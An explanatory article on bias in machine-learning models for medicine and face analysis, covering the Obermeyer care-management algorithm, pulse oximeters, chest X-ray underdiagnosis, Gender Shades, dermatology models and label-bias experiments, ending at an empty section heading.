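Many US health systems run care-management programs, which give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to help choose patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients.

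The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but did not use race. If a patient's score was in the top 3%, the hospital automatically identified them for the program. It asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

The score predicted a patient's total medical spending in the following year, using spending as a stand-in for health need. It predicted spending about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later spending averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

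But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic identification, they averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Clinical measurements also showed that they had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia.

The algorithm could predict spending accurately but still misjudge health because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons. Poorer patients may struggle to get to appointments or take time away from work and children, even with insurance. Black patients may also trust the health system less, and doctors may treat them differently.

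Suppose one patient has five conditions and costs $6,000 a year because he often can't get to the clinic. Another has four conditions, attends every appointment and costs $8,000. An accurate model of spending will rank the second patient higher, although the first is sicker. As with arrest data, more records of the same kind would not have fixed this.

### What happened when researchers changed the label

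To estimate how many Black patients were missing out, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing white patients just above the cut-off with Black patients just below it whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the cut-off were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

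No real algorithm could be expected to achieve that, because the exchange used patients' actual health in the year the algorithm was meant to predict. A fairer test is to train new models on the same patients and inputs but with different labels. Obermeyer and colleagues did this with three labels, again leaving out race. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions |
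|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Spending on emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from spending to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top 3%. That group then accounted for more of the illness and less of the spending, so a health system that mainly wanted to reduce costs might still prefer the spending label. The illness label may have a milder version of the same problem, because a condition usually enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it.

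Doctors made the final enrollment decisions but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health at each score.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it replaced the spending label with an index that combined health and spending, keeping the same inputs and training method. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions, in a trial version that the company had not yet put into use. In June 2026, Obermeyer discussed the industry's progress since then on *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, a podcast from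 the health-policy organization KFF.

### When the sensor is less accurate for some patients

Medical measurements can be biased too. A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a finger and estimates the blood's oxygen level from how much of each gets through. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and the device can overstate oxygen levels in patients with darker skin.

Suppose a hospital gives oxygen to anyone with a blood-oxygen reading below 90%. Two patients have a true level of 88%, but the oximeter shows 88% for one and 91% for the other, who has darker skin, so only the first patient gets oxygen.

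The effect on a model depends on how its developer uses the readings. The reading may be an input, with a reliable record, such as whether the patient died, as the label. In that case, a model with information about skin tone and enough cases from patients with darker skin could learn that a reading of 91% is more dangerous for some patients. But if the label is whether the oxygen reading is low, the second patient is labeled healthy, and adding similar patients would add more wrong labels.

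A more accurate sensor would solve both problems. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance that recommends, but does not require, that manufacturers test oximeters on more people with a wider range of skin tones.

### Missed illness in chest X-rays

Image models could help hospitals decide which patients a doctor should see first. If a model wrongly labels a sick patient as healthy, that patient may wait longer for treatment. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) measured how often models made this error in different groups of patients, using 707,626 X-rays from three public data sets: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, and ChestX-ray14 from the clinical center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

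The models predicted whether each X-ray would have the label "no finding", meaning no recorded disease. In the Boston data, they wrongly classified ill patients as healthy more often if those patients were female, Black, Hispanic, under 20 or insured through Medicaid, the US program for people on low incomes. This error was often even more common among patients who belonged to two of these groups. For instance, the models missed illness more often in Hispanic women than in white women.

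The models also missed illness most often in women and younger patients in the Stanford data and in all three data sets combined. But in the NIH data, they missed it most often in men and people over 80. That data set has few patients over 80, and the NIH center admits only people with illnesses it is studying, so its patients may differ from those of an ordinary hospital.

Groups with more missed illness generally had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that random error would have increased both, and that the models were instead selectively missing illness in underserved groups. They suspected that doctors had missed illness in the same groups, and that the models had learned this pattern from the records and made it worse.

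### Did the models learn doctors' mistakes?

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that differences in disease rates could produce the same pattern, even with correct labels. Suppose 100 younger and 100 older patients have X-rays that are equally hard to read, and 60 of the younger patients are healthy but only 20 of the older ones are. A model that can tell age from the image will make the fewest errors if it calls all the younger patients healthy and all the older ones ill. It then misses all 40 younger patients who are ill and raises false alarms for all 20 older patients who are healthy.

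Disease rates differed by age. In the Stanford data, 7% to 9% of X-rays from white, Asian and Black women over 40 had no finding, compared with 14% to 21% for women under 40. The shares varied less by race, so differences in disease rates are a better explanation for the age gaps than for the racial ones.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also found that the models' "healthy" labels were more often correct for women than for men, and for younger patients than for older ones, which fits this explanation. This is the same conflict between measures as in the COMPAS dispute.

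Bernhardt and colleagues also pointed out that the test data came from the same records as the training data, so any mistakes the doctors made would be in both. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients in a group are ill, but doctors recorded 100 of those 500 as healthy. When tested against these records, a model that copies the doctors appears to make no errors, even though it misses 20% of the ill patients. A model that correctly identifies all 500 appears to raise 100 false alarms.

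However, this second problem can't by itself explain what Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found. When doctors underdiagnose a group, a correct model appears to raise too many false alarms in that group, but the researchers found too few. Because of this problem, the true rate of missed illness could be higher than the rate they measured.

The remedy depends on the cause. If disease rates are responsible, a developer can reweight the training data or adjust the thresholds. If doctors missed illness more often in one group, experts have to relabel the images. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) also argued in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* that researchers should account for other differences between the groups.

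According to The Pathologist, a trade magazine, Seyyed-Kalantari's team accepted several criticisms from Bernhardt and colleagues, including those about disease rates and biased training data, but maintained that developers must deal with the biases before hospitals use such models. The team had already argued in its original paper that more missed diagnoses harm a group even if a lower disease rate causes them.

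*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found similar gaps in a newer model trained on images and text together. On the Boston X-rays, its rate of missed illness differed by around 20% between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Groups with more missed illness again had fewer false alarms, so differences in disease rates could again explain part of the gap.

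### Are the smaller groups always worse off?

In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained a model on each of several public data sets and compared each model's performance by sex and age. PadChest, which Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had not used, comes from a hospital in Spain. Each table cell gives the group's share of the data, followed by the model's average AUC across five diseases and "no finding".

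| | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34%, 0.80 | 45%, 0.90 | 53%, 0.91 |
| Men | 66%, 0.85 | 55%, 0.93 | 47%, 0.96 |
| Under 40 | 19%, 0.60 | 32%, 0.85 | 6%, 0.68 |
| 40 to 64 | 49%, 0.88 | 56%, 0.94 | 31%, 0.97 |
| 65 and over | 32%, 0.75 | 12%, 0.61 | 63%, 0.82 |

Rafferty and Rajan attribute the gaps largely to under-representation. This fits the low scores for patients under 40 in CheXpert and PadChest. But women are the majority in PadChest, and the model still has a lower AUC for them than for men. Patients aged 65 and over make up nearly two-thirds of that data set, and the model is much less accurate for them than for those aged 40 to 64. Adding more older patients might therefore do little to improve its accuracy for that group.

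Inaccurate labels may contribute to the gaps. Software extracted most of the labels in these data sets from radiologists' written reports, and it can mislabel "no evidence of pneumonia" as pneumonia. Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to check 120 images each from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. They agreed with 49% and 50% of the CheXpert labels, and 52% and 59% of the MIMIC-CXR labels.

Some of those disagreements came from images that were hard to read, since the radiologists also disagreed with each other on about a fifth of them. But when at least one radiologist rejected a CheXpert label, the original report supported the radiologist in 64 of 70 cases. The check gave rare and common labels equal weight, so agreement across the full data sets could be higher. It also didn't compare label errors by sex or age, so it can't show how much of each gap those errors explain.

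### Does a fair model stay fair at a new hospital?

Hospitals often buy models that a developer trained elsewhere. Rafferty and Rajan tested how well one type of model transferred between the data sets. The table gives its average AUC.

| Trained on | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on ChestX-ray14 | Tested on PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
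| CheXpert | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| PadChest | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The researchers tried seven types of model, and the AUC fell in 81 of 84 such transfers. They trained each model only once, though, so individual figures are unreliable. For example, another type of model trained on MIMIC-CXR had an AUC of 0.86 on PadChest, while the one in the table did no better than chance.

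Thresholds set on one data set also worked poorly on others. The MIMIC-CXR model in the table had an average false positive rate of 22% on its own data and 75% on CheXpert. One likely reason is that hospitals use different scanners and process images differently. A separate model could identify which of the four data sets an image came from about 98% of the time, so a disease model could also learn hospital features unrelated to disease.

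A model can become less fair in the same way. Suppose a developer sets separate thresholds for men and women so that a model misses 20% of ill patients in both groups. At a new hospital, the scanner produces slightly different images, which lowers everyone's scores a little. If a larger share of ill women than ill men had scores just above their threshold, the model might now miss 35% of ill women and 25% of ill men.

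Gichoya and colleagues showed that a model can learn to recognize race in an X-ray. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) later found that models that detect disease in X-rays, skin images and eye images use demographic information as a shortcut, meaning a correlation in the data with no clinical basis. Correcting the shortcuts narrowed the gaps between groups on data from the original source, but the models that were fairest on that data were often not the fairest on data from elsewhere. Models that encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer in new settings.

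*FairREAD* (2024) reports a more encouraging result for a method that first trains a model to discard demographic information from the image, then adds the patient's recorded demographics back and sets a separate threshold for each group. The researchers trained it on CheXpert and tested how well it detected an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs in MIMIC-CXR. It was both more accurate and fairer than the methods they compared it with. But this was a single transfer between two US hospitals, and a method can outperform others at a new hospital even if its own gaps between groups have grown.

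### Gaps between groups that nobody recorded

A hospital can compare a model's error rates by race or age only if it has recorded those details, and the model may also fail on groups defined by something else. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) looked for such groups among the CheXpert chest X-rays analyzed by a model that detects enlarged hearts. They used a second, general-purpose model to describe what each image looked like. An algorithm then sorted the images into 15 groups based on those descriptions and the first model's predictions.

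The table compares some recorded groups with two of the 15 discovered ones, with an enlarged heart as the positive outcome.

| | Accuracy | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All test images | 87% | 47% | 6% |
| Women | 87% | 46% | 7% |
| Men | 88% | 48% | 6% |
| White patients | 87% | 43% | 6% |
| Black patients | 83% | 60% | 11% |
| Discovered group, with many heavier men | 89% | 10% | 5% |
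| Discovered group, with mostly positive predictions | 61% | 98% | 98% |

Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the discovered groups, a far wider range than between men and women or between racial groups. But the share of images that showed an enlarged heart also ranged from 8% to 61%, and this affects accuracy even when a model's true and false positive rates are the same in every group. If the model's overall rates applied to every group, its accuracy would still be about 90% where 8% of images showed an enlarged heart and 65% where 61% did. Differences in disease rates alone could therefore produce most of the range in accuracy.

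High accuracy can also hide missed diagnoses. In the group with many heavier men, the model was 89% accurate because few people in the group had enlarged hearts, but it missed about 90% of those who did. The true positive rate, which does not depend directly on how common the disease is, ranged from 10% to 98% across the discovered groups.

Even so, the comparison with race and sex isn't quite fair to the model, because the algorithm used the model's predictions to form its groups, while a patient's race and sex don't depend on those predictions. The algorithm was therefore likely to find some groups in which the model nearly always predicted yes and others in which it nearly always predicted no.

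Some discovered groups pointed to causes that a hospital could investigate. How the technician took the X-ray mattered more than most patient characteristics. For example, the heart looks larger when the beam passes from front to back than when it passes from back to front. Another group contained many patients with pacemakers. Bissoto and colleagues retrained the model to do better on that group. Among pacemaker patients, its accuracy, averaged over those with and without enlarged hearts, rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. That test used only 200 images, so the improvement could be due to chance.

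Manufacturers rarely publish enough for buyers to check for such problems. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of FDA-approved AI medical devices in which fewer than 4% came with information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% came with results by age.

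## When has adding data from missing groups narrowed the gap?

When a company doesn't publish results by group, outsiders can sometimes test its product. In 2017, researchers tested three commercial programs that label a face in a photo as male or female. All three did worst on darker-skinned women, and within months of hearing this, the companies had released versions with much smaller gaps between groups. This is the best-known success for representative data, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the improvement came from new training photos. Medical experiments give more direct evidence because the researchers controlled the training data.

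### Gender Shades and the second audit

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found that lighter-skinned people made up 80% of one existing set of test photos and 86% of another. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the first set. So they built a new set, in which 21% were darker-skinned women, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest).

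The table gives the share of faces each program got wrong in 2017. The last row comes from August 2018, when Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test on the same portraits.

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
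| Gap between worst and best group, 2017 | 20.8 points | 33.8 points | 34.4 points |
| Gap between worst and best group, 2018 | 1.5 points | 3.6 points | 16.7 points |

Poor photos don't explain the 2017 gaps. Some of the African portraits were of lower quality than the European ones, but South Africa's were comparable and showed the same pattern. Among the South Africans, Microsoft's program made no errors on men or lighter-skinned women but misclassified 24% of darker-skinned women.

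The improvement did not make the programs noticeably less accurate for any group. Error rates for lighter-skinned men were already below 1% and hardly changed, while each program's overall error rate fell by 6 to 8 percentage points.

Raji and Buolamwini also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the first audit. Amazon's program misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, while neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men. This suggests that public criticism pushed the first three companies to act, but it isn't proof, according to a commentary in Communications of the ACM. Nobody had measured the Amazon and Kairos programs in 2017, so they may have been improving too.

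It is also unclear how much the data contributed. IBM and Microsoft emphasized broader training data when they announced their new versions, but they may have changed their algorithms and training methods too. They also had a description of the test set, which would have let them tune their programs to similar portraits. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its copy of the test, compared with the 17% that Raji and Buolamwini found, because IBM counted only the predictions its program was at least 99% confident about.

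### Face recognition since then

Face recognition is a different task, in which a program decides whether two photos show the same person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests these programs for many developers, found in 2019 that most of them had different error rates for different groups. False matches, in which a program mistakes two people for the same person, were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the program.

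NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose tables date from March 2025, ranks face recognition programs by how far their false match rates differ across 50 groups, defined by sex, age and region of birth. It also explains why diverse training data can fix only part of the problem. False matches vary between groups even when the photos are excellent, and one possible cause is under-representation in the training data. Misses, in which a program fails to match two photos of the same person, depend heavily on the photo. For example, poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a badly adjusted camera can catch a very tall person at the wrong angle, so a border agency with these problems needs better cameras and lighting.

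Small differences in the false match rate matter more when police search a large database. NIST sets each program's threshold so that it wrongly matches 3 in 100,000 pairs overall. At that rate, a search of 100,000 people from the suspect's group would return about 3 wrong matches. If the rate for that group were ten times higher, the same search would return about 30.

The harm also depends on what people do with a face recognition match. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine wrongful US arrests linked to misidentification as of March 2026. One of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant when she was detained for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect wasn't pregnant. Better training data might have prevented the false match, but police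 might also have avoided the arrest by checking the footage carefully.

Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May 2026 that gaps between groups were shrinking among the newest programs for a related task, estimating a person's age from a photo. More diverse training data is only one possible reason.

### Changing only the sex ratio

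In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues avoided the main weakness of the face audits by varying only the proportion of women in the training data. They trained models to detect 14 chest diseases in the NIH X-rays, using training sets that were 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% female. They kept the total number of images constant, as well as the number of cases of each disease in men and women. They repeated the experiment 20 times with different random selections of images.

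Models trained only on men had lower AUCs for women than models trained only on women, and the reverse was true for men. Even when one sex made up 25% of the training data, models did significantly worse on that sex, on average across the diseases, than models trained on equal numbers of men and women. The main pattern also held for two other types of model and for the CheXpert X-rays.

The most useful result for a developer with a fixed budget is that models trained on equal numbers of men's and women's images did about as well on each group as models trained only on that group. In the college example, balancing the data only moved errors from one group to the other. Here, replacing half of the men's images with women's greatly broadened what the model could learn, while the images removed seem to have added little to its performance on men.

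However, the result may apply mainly to models that had no earlier training on X-rays. Larrazabal and colleagues started with a model trained on everyday photos. Alloula and colleagues found no benefit from changing the sex ratio in X-rays from Boston, but their model had already trained on a random sample of those X-rays, which included both sexes.

### Retraining on confirmed skin diagnoses

Most of the public images for training skin-cancer models show light skin. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, which pooled earlier studies, found that AUCs were on average 0.07 lower on darker skin.

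For *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (2022), Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues collected 656 photos of growths and other skin problems that Stanford doctors had biopsied. Of these, 208 showed light skin (Fitzpatrick types I and II) and 207 showed dark skin (types V and VI). They matched these two groups as closely as they could on diagnosis, age, sex and photo date. The light-skin group included 49 cancers and the dark-skin group included 48.

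A model called DeepDerm detected 69% of cancers on light skin and 23% of those on dark skin. The researchers then retrained it and a second model, HAM 10000, on 60% of the photos, used 20% to choose the best version, and tested on the rest. They did this 20 times with different random splits. The table gives AUCs for telling cancers from harmless conditions.

| | Light skin, before | Dark skin, before | Light skin, after | Dark skin, after |
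|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Both gaps disappeared after retraining, even though each round used only about 124 photos of dark skin, 29 of them showing cancer. DeepDerm went from useless on dark skin to moderately accurate.

But the new photos were unfamiliar to the models in more than skin tone. HAM 10000 had trained entirely on images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument, while the new photos mostly came from smartphones. Two-thirds of the cancers on dark skin were also uncommon types, compared with one in seven on light skin. When the researchers left out uncommon diseases, the original gap narrowed slightly for these two models and vanished for a third, so some of the benefit of retraining may have come from examples of uncommon cancers. The study did not include a version retrained only on light-skinned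 patients, which would have helped to separate these effects.

The biopsies were essential because dermatologists, whom developers often ask to label images by eye, can miss cancers. Daneshjou and colleagues had three dermatologists label the same photos. Even among common diseases, the majority vote identified 93% of the cancers on light skin and 62% of those on dark skin. The second figure comes from only 16 cancers, but if it is roughly right, training data labeled this way would mark over a third of cancers on dark skin as harmless.

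### Collecting new cases or reweighting old ones

Daneshjou and colleagues also tried to close the gap without new images by training DeepDerm on its original data with three methods meant to make a model work more evenly across groups. One method, a form of reweighting, concentrates on whichever group has the highest error. The AUC for dark skin stayed between 0.45 and 0.50.

This was a hard test for those methods because they couldn't target dark skin directly. *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2021) explains that the original images had no skin-type labels, so the researchers grouped them by source and assumed that skin tone varied between sources. The methods might have done more with better labels, but weighting the data can't add types of cases that are missing from it.

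Reweighting makes more sense than collecting new data when a data set already has many varied examples of a group but the majority outnumbers them. It's also much cheaper, and it avoids the harm that collecting new cases can do to the people they are meant to help. After the Gender Shades audit, IBM built a more diverse set of faces from photos on Flickr, whose users had never agreed to appear in a face-recognition data set.

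### When the missing group is a disease

Two recent dermatology studies suggest that developers should check for missing diseases as well as missing patient groups. *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye and colleagues, 2025) tested a skin-diagnosis model in two clinical settings. The model was right in 71% of cases in the setting where it did worse. Dermatologists were right in 87% of cases there, compared with 79% in the other setting, so the cases weren't unusually hard for people.

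The researchers found no link between patients' demographics and the model's errors, but several types of disease did predict errors. When they resampled the test cases to give both settings the same mix of diseases as the training data, the model's accuracy was 84% in one setting and 79% in the other. The mix of diseases therefore accounted for much of the gap. Training on more cases of the rarer conditions improved the model, and its accuracy became comparable in the two settings without resampling. The model came from a commercial teledermatology system, so of the medical studies here, this is the closest to a success in a working service.

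Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with public data in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026). They measured accuracy as the share of correct answers in each category, averaged across categories. A model trained on skin cancers scored 0.62 on conditions it was trained on and 0.21 on a set made up mostly of rashes, infections and other conditions it wasn't trained on, where guessing would score about 0.14. In Daneshjou and colleagues' photos, accuracy differed by 0.10 to 0.18 between the best and worst skin-tone groups, depending on the model, and the worst group wasn't always the darkest.

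This is weak evidence that skin tone matters less than disease. The tests had different numbers of categories, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Each of the three skin-tone groups had only 55 to 77 test images, so some gap between the best and worst groups would appear by chance.

A suitable model may need only a few new cases. Kunwor and colleagues kept each model's internal calculations fixed and trained only a simple final step. With ten labeled examples per category, a model already trained on a wide range of skin diseases scored 0.41, slightly better than with the full training set. The cancer model scored 0.19 with the same number of examples. Its earlier training had apparently left it unable to tell the new conditions apart, so a few more labels didn't help.

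### What the successful cases have in common

Adding data from missing groups helped most when their images looked different from those of other groups. Female and male chests differ on an X-ray, for example, and melanoma looks different on dark skin. Alloula and colleagues propose that a group's share of the training data matters when a model represents that group's images differently from everyone else's. If it represents them similarly, it can apply what it learned from one group to another. In one of their experiments, a skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its final training included none from that source.

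The outcome also meant the same thing for everyone, since a biopsy identifies cancer in the same way whatever the patient's skin tone. Arrests and medical spending did not measure crime and health consistently across groups.

The skin-cancer experiment had reliable labels. The X-ray labels were less reliable, but balancing the data still helped. Random label errors that affect men and women equally reduce a model's accuracy without necessarily favoring either sex. Errors concentrated in one group are more dangerous, and the dermatologists' votes show how easily they could arise.

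### Diverse data for testing

A developer needs diverse test data even if diverse training data wouldn't improve the model. If Buolamwini and Gebru had used a test set with the same makeup as the one that was 4.4% darker-skinned women, the average error rate of Microsoft's program would have been about 2%, instead of the 6% on their own set. The program's error rate for darker-skinned women would have been the same in both cases, but an average of 2% would have given Microsoft little reason to look further.

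Test data should usually contain enough people from each group to measure the model's errors for that group, whatever the group's share of the population. If a model detects 70% of the 48 cancers in a group, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. With 400 cancers, it would be about 4.5 points. Developers must also keep these cases out of training, since a model can do well on images it was trained on and still fail on new ones.

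The group labels need to be accurate too. The review *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* notes that the Fitzpatrick scale was not designed as a general measure of skin tone. Kunwor and colleagues add that it describes how skin responds to ultraviolet light. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* recommends measuring skin tone directly where possible, including enough uncommon cancers, and reporting the uncertainty in each group's results. Otherwise researchers can't tell whether a difference comes from pigmentation, the mix of diseases or how the photos were taken.

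In HCPLive's *What Dermatologists Can Do to Make AI More Equitable* (2026), Daneshjou called on developers to test for equity while they build a system, not only after launch. If they find a gap while building it, they can still change which cases they collect.

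## Why does more balanced data sometimes change nothing or do harm?

Adding records from a group may not help that group, and may make the model less accurate for it, if the records have unreliable labels or repeat what the model has already learned. Researchers have tested this by removing groups from training data, corrupting their labels and merging records from different hospitals.

### Removing a whole group

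Ceccon and colleagues removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data for eight combinations of data set and protected attribute. In a separate experiment, they kept the group but changed some of its favorable labels to unfavorable ones, for instance by recording a high earner as a low earner. They left the test data unchanged and trained each model ten times.

The table gives the equal-opportunity gap in percentage points. The positive outcome is the one that benefits the person, such as a high income, no new arrest or a diagnosis that leads to treatment. The AUC column shows how well the other inputs predict a person's group. A † marks a statistically significant change from the original gap.

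| Data and groups | AUC for predicting group | Original gap | Group removed | 20% of labels flipped | All labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 0.93 | 8 | 21† | 21† | 55† |
| Income, by marital status | 0.99 | 36 | 29† | 43† | 63† |
| Communities' violent crime, by race | 0.98 | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67† |
| Chest X-rays, by sex | 0.998 | 1 | 6† | 9† | 48† |
| Skin photos, by skin type | 0.89 | 9 | 11 | 16† | 28† |
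| German Credit, by age | 0.79 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25† |
| COMPAS, by race | 0.69 | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Employment, by race | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

Removing the group entirely widened the gap significantly in only two of the eight cases. Even in those cases, keeping a small share of the group could be enough to prevent this. When the researchers removed 80% of the women from the income data, leaving more than a thousand, the gap was 9 points, almost the same as with all of them.

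Removing unmarried people from the training data narrowed the gap by marital status. In the original data, 45% of married people had high incomes, compared with 7% of unmarried people, so a model trained only on married people probably predicts high incomes more readily for everyone. It correctly identified 37% of unmarried high earners, up from 29%. With a random forest, which combines many decision trees, removal had larger effects in the same directions. The gap between men and women grew from 10 points to 30, and the gap by marital status shrank from 31 points to 16.

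However, some of these tests were too imprecise to show that removal had no effect. The German Credit gap varied so much between training runs that the test could easily have missed a 10-point change. Several of the removed groups were also small. Non-white people made up only 11% of the employment data, so removing them changed the training set very little.

### Adding people with the wrong labels

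Flipping a fifth of the favorable labels in the income data did about as much damage as removing every woman. The model's true positive rate for women fell from 53% to 40%, while the rate for men stayed at 61%. In the chest X-rays, flipping the same share of labels widened the gap between men and women more than removing all the women did.

Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers have overemphasized under-representation and that label bias matters more. The experiment somewhat favors that conclusion. Changing a group's favorable labels to unfavorable ones teaches a model to give that group fewer favorable predictions, which the true positive rate measures, while removing people from the group doesn't push the model in any particular direction.

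They also tested the two problems together. With 20% of the favorable labels flipped, the gap was wider in six of the eight cases when the training data included the group than when they left it out. So a developer who collects more records from a badly labeled group may make the model worse for that group. But only the 13-point difference for marital status was clearly larger than the variation between runs, and including unmarried people had widened that gap even with the original labels.

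The researchers also flipped labels at random, whereas real errors tend to cluster, for instance among patients who can't easily get to a clinic. Their "unbiased" test sets were random samples of the original data, which may already contain label errors. In the COMPAS data, for example, the test label was still whether a person was arrested again, which can differ from whether they committed another crime.

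The data sets are old, too. The income records come from the 1994 US census, and the German loans are in Deutsche Marks. Ceccon and colleagues warn developers not to treat their results as a reason to neglect inclusion. They recommend saving good records from a group for testing if those records are scarce.

### Why label errors do more harm when a model can recognize the group

Label bias did the most damage where the other inputs were strong proxies for the protected attribute. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, explain why. For any set of inputs, a model trained on plenty of data learns an average of what the labels show for each group:

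estimate = (chance of being in A × recorded rate in A) + (chance of being in B × recorded rate in B)

A group's recorded rate is the share of its members with particular inputs whom the records list as having the outcome. The chance that a person belongs to each group also depends on the inputs, so proxies for group membership determine how much weight each group's labels get.

Suppose 60% of patients in both groups who have a certain mark on their X-ray are ill. Doctors record every illness in group A but miss a quarter of those in group B, so the recorded rates are 60% in group A and 45% in group B. The model flags anyone whose estimated risk is above 50%.

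| | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image reveals the group | 60% | 45% | A only |
| It doesn't, and B makes up half of the records | 52.5% | 52.5% | Both |
| It doesn't, and B makes up 80% of the records | 48% | 48% | Nobody |

If the image reveals the group, only B is harmed. If it doesn't, A's correct labels can protect B, as in the second row. But if the hospital then collects many more badly labeled records from B, the model misses ill patients in both groups. The equal-opportunity gap is zero in the last two rows, so an audit that measured only the gap would not detect the change.

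The COMPAS data, where the inputs reveal relatively little about race, show a similar pattern. When Ceccon and colleagues flipped all the favorable labels for Black defendants, the model's true positive rate fell from 68% to 7% for Black defendants and from 85% to 22% for white defendants. The gap narrowed slightly, from 17 to 15 percentage points, but the model now missed most positive cases in both groups.

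Jones and colleagues tested the idea on 11 combinations of medical data set and protected attribute. The AUC for predicting the group ranged from 0.64 (sex from retinal photos) to 0.99 (sex from chest X-rays). They relabeled a quarter of the ill patients in one group as healthy and compared the resulting models with models trained on the original labels. Accuracy did not fall significantly in any combination where the AUC was below 0.9. Above 0.9, accuracy for the mislabeled group generally fell more when the group was easier to recognize, and the other group was mostly unharmed.

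One possible response to biased labels is to hide the group from the model. Ceccon and colleagues removed the inputs most strongly correlated with sex from the income data, one at a time, and found that flipped labels then widened the gap less. But this is much harder with images. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) found that models that outline structures in images encoded more information about the group when trained on biased labels. Methods that suppressed this information did no better than ordinary training, and could reduce the gap by making results worse for the better-off group.

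*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. If the people and labels in use follow the same pattern as the training data, hiding useful group information from a model can only make its predictions worse. Hiding it may help if the pattern is a bias that won't be present in use. Bernhardt and colleagues raised two causes of bias, differences in disease rates and faulty labels. Jones and Glocker add a third, which is that groups can differ in how advanced a disease is when doctors take the scan. Relabeling the images would not help patients whose doctors sent them for a scan too late.

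### When does a group's share of the data matter?

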